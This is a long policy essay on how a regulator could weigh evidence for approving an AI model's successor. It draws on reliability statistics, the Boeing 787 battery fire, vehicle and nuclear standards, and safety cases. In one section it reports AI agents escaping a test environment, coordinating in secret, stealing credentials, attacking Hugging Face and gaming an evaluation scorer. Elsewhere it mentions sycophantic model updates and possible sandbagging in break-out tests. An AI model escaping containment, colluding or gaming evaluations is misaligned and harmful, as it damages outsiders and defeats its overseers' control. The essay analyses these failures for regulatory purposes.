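In the middle column, the result never improves beyond one in 1,000. The assessor has said only that A is at least that good and that B is at least as good as A, so both may be exactly that good, and no number of clean tests contradicts this. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests alone would rule out a rate above one in 3,300 at 95 per cent confidence, so by that point the old record adds nothing. The last column improves because there is at least a 40 per cent chance that both systems are perfect, and each clean test makes that more likely, but the developer of Model A cannot credibly claim such a chance.

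Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who treats a changed system, B, exactly like the original, A, before testing B can be too optimistic, even if B is certainly no worse. In one example, A's expected failure probability is one in 1,000 and B then passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who started from A's range of possible failure rates would conclude that B fails about once in 112,000 demands. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, B fails about once in 38,000 demands.

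This is because the possible failure rates for A include some very high ones, which tests without failures soon rule out. If B is better than A only in those cases, it may be mediocre instead of terrible, and a mediocre system is more likely to pass the tests.

These formulas can be applied to Models A and B if the authority accepts some generous assumptions. Suppose the authority is 95 per cent sure that Model A fails no more than once in 600 million conversations, and 90 per cent sure that Model B is no worse. Without any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability for Model B is 15 per cent per conversation. A million representative trials without a failure would reduce this to about one in 16 million. If the authority is only 50 per cent sure that Model B is no worse, the same trials would give about one in 3 million.

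That is a substantial benefit from carrying evidence over, but somebody has to justify the confidence level it depends on. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which an assessor has expressed this confidence as a number. They suggest situations that could support it, such as fixing a known bug or adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. Even in such situations, a replacement part that is more reliable by its own specification can make the whole system less safe if the specification misrepresents what the system needs. Training a new model from scratch resembles none of these situations.

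#### Using the same system in a new context

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study the reverse case, in which the system stays the same but its surroundings change. A self-driving car has driven through the winter without a dangerous failure, and an assessor wants to know how far that record supports its use in the same city in summer. They write that current practice tends either to reuse such a record completely or to discard it.

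In their numerical example, the assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than one in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events. Before seeing any record, the assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each season, that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of the total in summer and 14 per cent in winter.

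The published confidence in the summer claim is 84.4 per cent with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 per cent, where it levels off. About 120 additional clean summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount.

A simplified version shows why the confidence levels off. Suppose the car either practically never fails in a season ("safe") or fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios ("unsafe"). The following beliefs satisfy all the assessor's conditions.

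| Possibility | Belief before any driving | After a very long clean winter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both seasons | 70 per cent | 87.5 per cent |
| Safe in winter, unsafe in summer | 10 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Unsafe in winter, safe in summer | 10 per cent | 0 |
| Unsafe in both | 10 per cent | 0 |

A long clean winter rules out the two possibilities in which the car is unsafe in winter. It cannot distinguish between the other two, because the car is safe in winter under both. Confidence in summer safety therefore cannot exceed 87.5 per cent, however many winters the car completes. The 200 clean summer scenarios raise this limit to just under 90 per cent, and only more summer driving can raise it further.

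In this simplified version, confidence is 83 per cent with no winter record and 87 per cent after 1,000 winter scenarios. Both figures are slightly lower than the published ones, which are meant to be the lowest the conditions allow. The published figures are therefore better read as an illustration than a guarantee.

The same limit applies to Model A's record. If Model A had completed 1.8 trillion conversations instead of 1.8 billion, the authority could be more certain that Model A is safe, but it would still have learned nothing about whether Model B could be unsafe even if Model A is safe.

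Neither method fully covers Model B, which has different weights from Model A and does different work. Littlewood and colleagues consider a changed system in the same environment, while Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the system stays the same and leave changes to it for future work. The units also differ, since a conversation with Model A may last a few minutes and a task for Model B several hours.

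### Whether successors are at least as safe

A new model is often safer than the last because its developer has learned from experience and improved the training, but an episode at OpenAI shows that this is not always so.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users were using. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had experience with such changes, having already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

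OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI released the model.

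As with the 737 MAX, people had checked the changes separately and missed their combined effect. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because the flattery was frequent and users complained about it, but such complaints would not have revealed a rare and hidden failure.

Failures attract more publicity than improvements, so one well-known failure does not show how often a new model is worse than the one it replaces. To estimate this, the authority could ask the developer for a list of every past replacement, judged by tests that the developer had chosen before seeing the results. The list would be short, so even a perfect record would leave some doubt. Suppose a developer has replaced its model ten times and the new one was never worse. An assessor who initially considered every rate equally likely would put the chance that the next model is also no worse at 11 in 12, or about 92 per cent,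 leaving an 8 per cent chance that it is worse. This estimate also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

### What Model B would need

The authority can reuse evidence about the developer's practices and isolation software when it considers the request to continue training. An auditor would first have to confirm that neither has changed and that the developer still follows its procedures. Evaluators would then have to try to break the isolation using the current version of Model B, because isolation that contained Model A may not contain a more capable model.

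The authority can borrow the change control plan for the rest of the training run. The developer would specify in advance the kinds of training task, the tools the model may use, the amount of computing power, the points at which evaluators will test the model and the results that would stop the run. The developer would need new permission to add a tool or a new kind of task. Since nobody can predict all the abilities that training will produce, the plan should also require a pause if evaluators find a dangerous ability it does not mention. To prevent drift, evaluators would compare each intermediate version with the one the authority originally approved, as well as with the version before it.

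To release Model B, the developer would need direct evidence that it is no worse than Model A. Evaluators could give both models the same tasks and tools, and count near misses such as attempts to use a stray password. If Model A makes such an attempt once in 1,000 tasks and Model B does so twice as often, evaluators would need about 19,000 tasks per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For an event that occurs once in a million tasks, they would need about 19 million per model.

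This comparison would cover only work that both models can do. Model A has no record of working alone for hours in a customer's systems, so the authority has no service evidence to carry over to Model B for that use. The developer would have to supply new tests of long unattended tasks and then build a separate service record, starting with few customers and limited access. If the developer wanted to use Model A's record sooner, it could first release Model B for the short, supervised tasks that Model A already performs.

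## Risks that no standard has foreseen

Every check proposed for Model B so far depends on somebody knowing what to look for. Evaluators can plant a stray password only if stray passwords have occurred to them, and reviewers can find a failure in a transcript only if they would recognise it as one. People who write standards have the same limitation. A standard can miss a risk in four ways:

- *A missing hazard.* A drop test for bicycle helmets does not reveal that the strap can catch on a climbing frame and strangle a child.
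- *A false assumption.* A fire door earns its rating while shut, but the staff wedge it open.
- *An outdated rule.* A helmet standard based on pedal-bicycle speeds stays in force after riders switch to electric bicycles that reach 45 kilometres an hour.
- *A misleading measure.* Volkswagen's diesel cars met US emission limits in the laboratory, where their software recognised the test, and exceeded them on the road.

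These gaps need different remedies. Listing more hazards does not correct a mistaken belief about one already listed, and revising a standard faster does not help if the new version measures the wrong thing.

### Aviation's special conditions

Aviation regulators have a procedure for design features they did not foresee when writing their rules. Under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA prescribes *special conditions* if it finds that its rules lack adequate safety standards for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. They apply only to the model for which the FAA issues them, so the agency can act without first writing a general rule.

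The FAA had been late to regulate a new type of battery before. According to its *Special Conditions* (2007), its general battery rules dated from 1965. Nickel-cadmium batteries then became common in small aeroplanes, and fires and failures increased, but the FAA did not add rules on these batteries for large aircraft until 1977 and 1978.

In September 2004, Boeing told the FAA that it planned to install large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. This time the agency acted years before the aircraft entered service.

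### The Boeing 787 battery

The FAA knew that lithium-ion batteries are more prone than older types to *thermal runaway*, in which a cell's heat drives reactions that produce more heat. Its nine conditions took effect in November 2007 and ranged from the control of charging to the storage of spares. Condition 2 required the design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 6 required protection against the greatest heat that a short circuit could produce, including one in an individual cell.

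The Air Line Pilots Association asked for a guaranteed way to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that its requirements were intended to prevent such fires and left the text unchanged.

Boeing then had to show that the battery met the conditions. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how. Boeing estimated that a cell would *vent*, or release its contents under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. It based the estimate on service experience. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in use, and none had failed.

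That record could have been long enough. A 787 battery has eight cells, so by the rule of three the claim needs about 240 million failure-free cell-hours at 95 per cent confidence, which 14,000 cells running continuously would accumulate in two years. But the record also had to come from comparable use, and the NTSB found no documented analysis that compared the loads and surroundings of an industrial cell with those of a cell in an aircraft, which changes altitude on every flight.

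On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found one of its two large batteries on fire. The airline had received the aircraft 18 days earlier. On 16 January, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then, the world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in service. The observed rate was nearly 400 times Boeing's estimate of the rate of such failures. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

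#### What the tests had not shown

In Boston, a short circuit inside one cell started a thermal runaway that spread to the other seven. Boeing had assumed a runaway would not spread, largely because of a single development test in 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent.

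GS Yuasa ran the test on a preproduction battery and did not ground it electrically, although an installed battery would be grounded. It also ran the test at the equipment bay's usual temperature, about 10 to 15°C, but the battery was approved for use up to 70°C. There is no record that anyone repeated the test.

The NTSB later had the nail test repeated at 70°C, and every cell in the battery went into thermal runaway. Japanese investigators ran the test on three batteries, and the runaway spread in two. The outcome varied so much that one good result established very little.

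Boeing and the FAA shared a belief about condition 2 that mattered even more than the weak test. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), their representatives testified that, during certification, they thought only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. The certification plan therefore included no test of a short circuit inside a cell. Yet as early as 2000, researchers supporting US government work on car batteries had established that such a short circuit could cause a thermal runaway, which could then spread. The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in a panel of independent experts as early as possible when it certifies new technology.

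#### What the special conditions caught

The special conditions served their purpose: the FAA recognised that its battery rules were outdated and identified the right danger five years before the fire. A further requirement would have added little, because condition 2 already prohibited what happened in Boston. The remaining problem was a false assumption about what could cause such an event.

Nobody had traced each special condition to the relevant hazards, the assumptions about them and the tests that supported the claim of compliance. The NTSB concluded that such a record would probably have shown that a test was missing. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* gives the probable cause of the incident as Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice this omission.

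Boeing's repair relied less on predicting what happens inside the battery. The company changed the battery, put it in a steel enclosure and added a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure and duct limit the damage even if engineers' predictions are wrong again.

An authority could write special conditions for Model B in the same way. It might require that the training run affect no computer outside the training environment. Judging by the 787, the developer should also have to list everything it believes could cause a breach, show which test covers each cause, and explain what would limit the harm if the list proved incomplete.

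### Standards that require a search for hazards

Two standards for road vehicles and other autonomous machines go further and make engineers look for hazards that nobody has listed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car's automatic braking system might detect a drinks can as an obstacle and stop the car on a motorway, even though every part works as specified. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it deals with malfunctions. Similarly, Model B's software could run without a fault while the agent uses a password that nobody meant it to use.

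Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They list conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun or a reflective road sign, then improve or restrict the driving function and test it under those conditions. They then look for unknown hazardous situations, for instance through long drives on public roads and simulations that combine conditions at random. They continue until the remaining risk meets a target they have set and justified.

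UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, requires a safety case for an autonomous product. It contains long lists of hazards, mistakes and neglected topics, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then examines the safety case.

UL 4600 requires the developer to keep monitoring, after release, for signs that an assumption in the safety case is false. If the case assumes that a car detects pedestrians at 50 metres, the developer counts late detections even when nobody is hurt. GS Yuasa's record of 14,000 cells could have supported a safety case of this kind, but the developer would have had to state the assumption that the earlier use was comparable and explain how it would discover an error in that assumption.

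UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for the product, and ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer set the target. Both therefore depend on someone's judgement that the search for unforeseen risks has gone far enough.

### Whether anyone can attest that the search was good enough

An assessor can confirm that a developer worked through the lists, brought in outsiders and recorded the findings. It is much harder to confirm that few hazards remain, although statistical methods can help somewhat.

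Suppose reviewers read 10,000 representative transcripts of Model B's work and sort the dangerous situations in them into kinds. Thirty of these kinds occur exactly once. According to an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, the chance that the next transcript contains a new kind is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 per cent. If Model B carried out a million tasks a day, it would meet dangerous situations missing from the reviewers' list about 3,000 times a day. The authority could ask the developer to have more transcripts reviewed until this daily number fell below an agreed level.

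A second method compares the results of two teams that search separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so its 30 are probably about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain unfound.

The comparison works only if the teams do not tend to overlook the same risks. Boeing's engineers and the FAA's both believed that overcharging was the only cause of a thermal runaway, so their agreement would have made the search look complete. Researchers who had worked on car batteries would have been a better second team. For Model B, the authority would want searchers with different training and employers, including some whose job is to attack computer systems.

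Both methods count hazards without measuring their severity, so the ten that remain may all be trivial, or one of them may be catastrophic. The first method also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which fails when attackers study the model. An assessor can therefore attest to the effort behind a search and how often it still finds new hazards, but not that no catastrophic hazard remains.

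Somebody also has to decide which results count and when to stop. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that AI developers make many such decisions and present them as technical ones. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra is able to do and counted its refusal of a dangerous request as a success, as if the model could have complied. This errs on the side of overstating the danger, which she considers defensible, but she objects that nothing marks it as a choice.

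She proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make these judgements, and that each developer be required to say what it decided and why. An assessor could then see that one company stopped searching much earlier than its competitors, although whether it stopped too early would still be a matter of opinion.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An evaluation meant to measure a danger thus harmed a company that had no part in it.

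OpenAI had given the agents broad hacking assignments to find out how capable they were. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the company had disabled its usual safeguards because it intended the agents to stay in an isolated test environment. The agents instead obtained credentials, moved through protected systems and downloaded source code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

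All four kinds of gap contributed, though not equally.

The hazard that no standard had foreseen was the scale of the agents' cooperation. Escapes were already known. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had published a report in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by leaving test environments. But OpenAI called the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

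Most of the damage came from the false assumption that the isolation would hold. OpenAI used this assumption to justify switching off the other safeguards, so little was left to stop the agents when the isolation failed. Similarly, on the 787, the belief that a thermal runaway would stay in one battery cell made it seem unnecessary to contain a fire in all eight. OpenAI also had evidence against its assumption. By 26 May its models had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed. The company later acknowledged that early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

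The isolation had also become *outdated*. It had contained earlier models, but that did not prove it would contain the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more closely with other agents.

The *misleading measure* was the test score. The Decoder reported early on that the agents were stealing the solutions to a benchmark. A month later, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Either way, they were pursuing the score by means the evaluators had not intended. A high score would have shown that the agents were skilled at hacking, but not that they were hacking a real company.

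Outsiders know less about this incident than accident investigators learned about the battery. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, limited it to the week of the attack and let the three researchers into its offices for only a few days. Most of what is known about the preceding weeks therefore comes from OpenAI. The researchers also used AI models to help analyse the records, and METR's chief scientist said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed these models. The NTSB, by contrast, took batteries apart, commissioned several laboratories and ran new tests.

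METR wants investigators of the worst AI incidents to be allowed, among other things, to run the models involved and examine their training data. Without this access, standards writers may learn that an assumption was false but not why anyone believed it.

#### What the codes required at the time

OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and two of the four risks that every signatory must consider, loss of control and large-scale cyber-attacks, resemble what happened. The Code's containment rules, however, are more specific about theft than about attacks on outsiders. A developer could isolate its models well enough to stop them copying out their own weights, as the Code requires, and its agents could still attack another company's servers. The Code's general rule covers such an attack by allowing development to continue only at an acceptable level of risk, but the developer decides what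 level is acceptable.

The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties, because its enforcement powers began a few weeks after the attack. California's SB 53 was in force, but it required OpenAI to provide only as much containment as the company had promised in its own framework.

The events of late May raise a separate problem, because the Code's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents, and an escape that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as one. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary and that companies should also have to report containment failures. Such a requirement would have given the authorities about six weeks' warning.

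### Slow standards and fast models

Standards bodies usually take years to agree on a text. The committee on lithium-ion batteries that the FAA convened in 2006 published its first standard in 2008. In August 2014, 19 months after the Boston fire, the NTSB was still waiting for a revision that would add a test of thermal runaway from an internal short circuit. The aviation committee on machine learning, formed in 2019, has not yet published its first standard.

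The EU's Code was much quicker to draft, taking nine months. When the European Commission published it in July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. A year later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

To keep the chapter up to date, the chairs proposed reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in very rare and exceptional cases. Emergency updates matter because regular reviews are slow. If a new hazard appears at a random moment in a two-year cycle, the next review begins a year later on average. A developer that releases a new model every six months will have released two by then.

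The Code can also cover a new risk without a change to its text. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four it lists, and under its recitals they should extrapolate from current trends when the science is incomplete. Everyone should also interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. If Boeing and the FAA had read condition 2 in light of its purpose, they would have looked for anything that could start a thermal runaway.

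However, open-ended duties are hard to enforce. The AI Office would have to show that a competent developer would have foreseen a danger nobody had yet described before it could fault the developer of Model B for an incomplete search. The developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that the state of the art did not include that danger.

Another way to shorten the delay is to publish good practice first and turn it into a standard later. The UK's AI Security Institute is well placed to do this because it tests models from several developers and has seen some models try to attack outsiders during those tests. It could publish guidance on containing an agent during an evaluation, revise it after each incident, and pass the practices that worked to a standards body. Developers could ignore the guidance without penalty until it became a standard.

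Martino Lena doubts that regulators should aim for fixed safety standards, because the technology changes so fast. Her doubt is reasonable for rules about model capabilities, since those rules can be out of date within months. Rules about containment should stay current longer, because they concern what gets out of the test environment, regardless of which model is being tested.

Officials can also check compliance with detailed rules, and a company that breaks one cannot easily claim to have complied. Suppose a rule had required developers to stop all work in a test environment as soon as any agent reached the internet, and to resume only after an outsider had confirmed the cause. OpenAI's team would not have had to judge in May how serious the signal was. The rule would probably have prevented the July attack, even if nobody who wrote it had imagined 700 agents cooperating on a message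 board.

Such a rule can itself become a misleading measure, because a developer might watch the one connection that inspectors check and neglect another. The authority could therefore set both general and detailed requirements for Model B's training run, as the FAA did when it combined a general ban on thermal runaway with specific rules for charging. The general requirement would forbid agents to affect any computer outside the environment, and the detailed ones would specify tests, alarms and the duty to stop. For each assumption behind its containment, the developer would also have to name in advance the observation that would disprove the assumption and the person who must then halt the run.

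## How the three kinds of evidence are combined

Regulators of nuclear plants and driverless cars already ask for several kinds of evidence before they approve a system. They have also had to decide what to do when one kind is weak or contradicts another.

### Britain's two legs for nuclear software

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), covers computers that protect nuclear plants, for instance by shutting down a reactor. It divides the argument for such a system into two "legs".

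One leg is *production excellence*, which means that the supplier followed current standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. The other is *independent confidence-building*, in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished software, its tests and the supplier's development process. Where practicable, they use different methods from the supplier's.

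Strong evidence from the supplier's production process can reduce what inspectors expect of the independent checks, and vice versa, but both must be sound. If the supplier's process had a weakness, the applicant must do extra work aimed at that weakness and may not also count that work as an independent check. If the independent team finds many faults, they cast doubt on the whole production process, so the applicant must correct them, search the process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

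The guide also limits the failure probability an applicant may claim. Without a robust justification, it should be no lower than about three in ten each time the system is needed. With both legs in place, ONR thinks the lowest figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system is one in 10,000. Showing this by statistical testing at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. ONR highly recommends such tests but wants the case to rest mainly on analysis of the design and code.

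Sizewell B, which began supplying electricity in 1995, applied an early form of this approach. It was the first British nuclear power station to rely on software for its main reactor protection system. Westinghouse supplied the system and checked it. Teams independent of the designers then analysed the source code mathematically, compared it with the compiled program and ran many simulated plant incidents. A second protection system, built without computers, can shut down the reactor if the software fails. In its guide, ONR still expects a non-computer alternative where a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions.

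The developer of Model B could try to build the same two legs. An outside team could examine its training practices and repeat its tests. The analysts at Sizewell B could also read the program and reason about what it would do, but nobody can yet do this reliably with the weights of a large neural network. The independent leg for Model B would therefore consist almost entirely of tests.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

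On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. One lets authorities approve a type of vehicle, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The other is a *global technical regulation*, which also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Each country still decides whether and how to apply the rules.

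The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the proposed global regulation requires of a maker:

- a safety management system
- validation by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task
- monitoring and reporting after deployment

The method that UNECE's experts developed beforehand also has an assessor audit the maker.

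Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in another. A simulator can run a million versions of a child stepping out between parked cars, but the results are unreliable if the simulated cameras detect more than real ones. To check the simulator, engineers repeat some of these scenes on a track with a real car and a dummy. Road tests add unplanned situations, and reports from service show whether the earlier estimates were right. For Model B, the equivalent of a track test would be to repeat some simulated tasks in a real but disposable company network and see whether the agent behaves the same way.

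The UN regulations on automated driving require the maker to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), so somebody must still judge what is reasonable. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

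### When compliance can carry the claim

The formula that Rushby and colleagues applied to aviation also shows how the evidence combines. The probability of *n* demands without failure is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that the system has no relevant fault and *q* is its failure rate per demand if it has one. Standards and design evidence support the estimate of *p*, and tests and service experience limit the plausible values of *q*.

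Conservative Bayesian inference uses the value of *q* that gives the worst forecast. The assessor therefore does not have to say how likely each possible value was before the tests, a judgement that few people could defend to a regulator.

The table shows how long a further stage of use may last if the authority requires at least a 95 per cent chance of completing it without a serious failure.

| Confidence that the system has no relevant fault (*p*) | Longest next stage, compared with the clean record so far |
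|---|---|
| 0 per cent | None |
| 10 per cent | One twenty-first |
| 50 per cent | One fifth |
| 90 per cent | Three times |
| 95 per cent or more | Any length |

In the bottom row, the claim rests on compliance because the first term of the formula already meets the authority's limit. The limit would still be met after a billion further demands. Tests still matter there, because a single failure would prove that the system had a fault.

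Further up the table, the record has to do most of the work. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and the system has completed 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure. The worst case is a faulty system that fails about once in 15,000 tasks:

1. Such a system had about a 14 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests.
2. The clean result therefore reduces the probability that the system is faulty from 90 to about 55 per cent.
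3. If it is faulty, it has about a 9 per cent chance of failing in the next 1,400 tasks.
4. The overall chance of a failure in those tasks is 55 per cent of 9 per cent, or about 5 per cent.

The authority could therefore allow 1,400 more tasks. With a *p* of 90 per cent, the same tests would support more than 90,000.

These results are sensitive to how much risk the authority accepts. If it requires a 99 per cent chance of no serious failure, a *p* of 90 per cent supports a stage less than a third as long as the record, instead of three times as long. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative and that evaluators notice every failure. These assumptions are hard to establish for a frontier model.

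Model B as a whole belongs in the top row because its developer cannot justify a substantial *p*. Good engineering could justify a substantial *p* for the software that isolates Model B's training environment, but only for the claim that this software meets its specification.

### When the evidence shares a false assumption

Two lines of evidence are worth much more than one only if they can go wrong separately. Suppose the compliance evidence and the tests for Model B each have a 10 per cent chance of misleading the authority. If these errors are independent, the chance that both mislead it is 1 per cent. But suppose half of each risk comes from a 5 per cent chance that an assumption behind both is false. Then the chance that both mislead it is slightly more than 5 per cent.

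The list of hazards is a likely source of error shared by all three kinds of evidence. The developer writes its requirements from the list, evaluators use it to choose their tasks, and the staff who review incidents use it to decide what counts as a serious failure. If the list omits the use of passwords the system happens to find, the authority may receive favourable evidence of all three kinds that is wrong because of the same omission.

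Safeguards can also fail together because they share a component. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both barriers through one internal service for fetching software packages, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). They left messages for each other in the service's files and used the service to reach the internet.

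ONR warns inspectors about applicants who add up small contributions from several modest safeguards, because it is hard to tell whether the safeguards' software could fail in the same way. In any one sequence of events, such safeguards together should get credit for stopping no more than about nine failures in ten, unless the applicant justifies them as rigorously as a full safety system. A developer might say that safety training, a filter and a monitor each stop nine in ten dangerous actions, so only one in 1,000 gets through. Under ONR's approach, the authority would assume that one in ten gets through.

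The best protection is evidence that depends on different assumptions. The authority could ask for a list of the assumptions behind each line of evidence and, where two lines share an assumption, look for a check that does not depend on it. For example, unplugging a network cable cuts the connection whether or not Model B recognises a test.

### Arguing the case for safety

In many industries, the developer has to explain in a safety case why all the evidence together is enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes them for models like Model B and divides a safety case into four components.

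The *objectives* define what is safe enough. In the paper's illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. The *arguments* are the reasons for concluding that the objectives have been met, and the *evidence* supports the arguments. The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the case holds, such as who may use the model and with what safeguards. The developer usually writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone presumes the system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise.

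According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, so a developer that has followed a standard, or its own safety framework, must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. The claim that it does is the sufficiency premise in the argument from compliance. The developer must defend this premise in a safety case but can take it for granted under a presumption of conformity.

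The next table outlines part of a safety case for continuing Model B's training. The last column lists questions a hostile reviewer might ask.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence might be enough | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The isolation software works as specified | Code review and tests traced to each requirement | People wrote the code to a specification that reviewers can check | Does the specification cover every shared service? |
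| Model B cannot get around it | Break-out attempts by experts and by Model B | The attackers had more time and information than agents in training will have | Did Model B hold back, and will more training make it better at this? |
| Staff would notice an attempt | The share of planted attempts that monitors caught | The planted attempts resemble what a model would do | Who chose them, and from what list? |
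| Staff would stop the run in time | Unannounced drills, timed from the first action | The drills involve the usual people and equipment | Would staff halt an expensive run at night on an unclear alert? |

#### Whether a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. The people who compiled it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Their trust in the service record weakened the other evidence, because it led them to search less carefully for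 flaws.

Feakins and colleagues fear that safety cases for frontier AI could become "paper safety", the term they use for cases that only rubber-stamp a conclusion. They think most work on these cases starts too late and presents a finished model as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument that the evidence is enough. They want developers to start before they build the model, when a newly discovered hazard can still change how they train it.

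The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases as a method because he thinks they have bad effects on people's reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues complain that testing can stop once a developer has a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development and that no safety-critical industry stops evaluating its systems at release.

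This is a good answer about how people should write safety cases, but the people who compiled the Nimrod's safety case also worked in an organisation that had rules for such cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing them with shorter "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea.

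A developer that must argue for safety has a motive to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour. The authority can counter this by paying a separate team, with the same access to the evidence, to argue that Model B is unsafe. The authority should also ask for one safety case covering both of the developer's requests. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions made in training affect the risk after release.

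### Approving a training run

Model B has no customers during training, so it has no service record of its own. It can harm outsiders only by reaching beyond the developer's computers, which the developer can cut off from the internet. After release, however, the agent needs access to customers' systems to be useful. Approval of training can therefore rely more on containment, monitoring and rules for stopping, and less on the model's good behaviour, than approval of release can.

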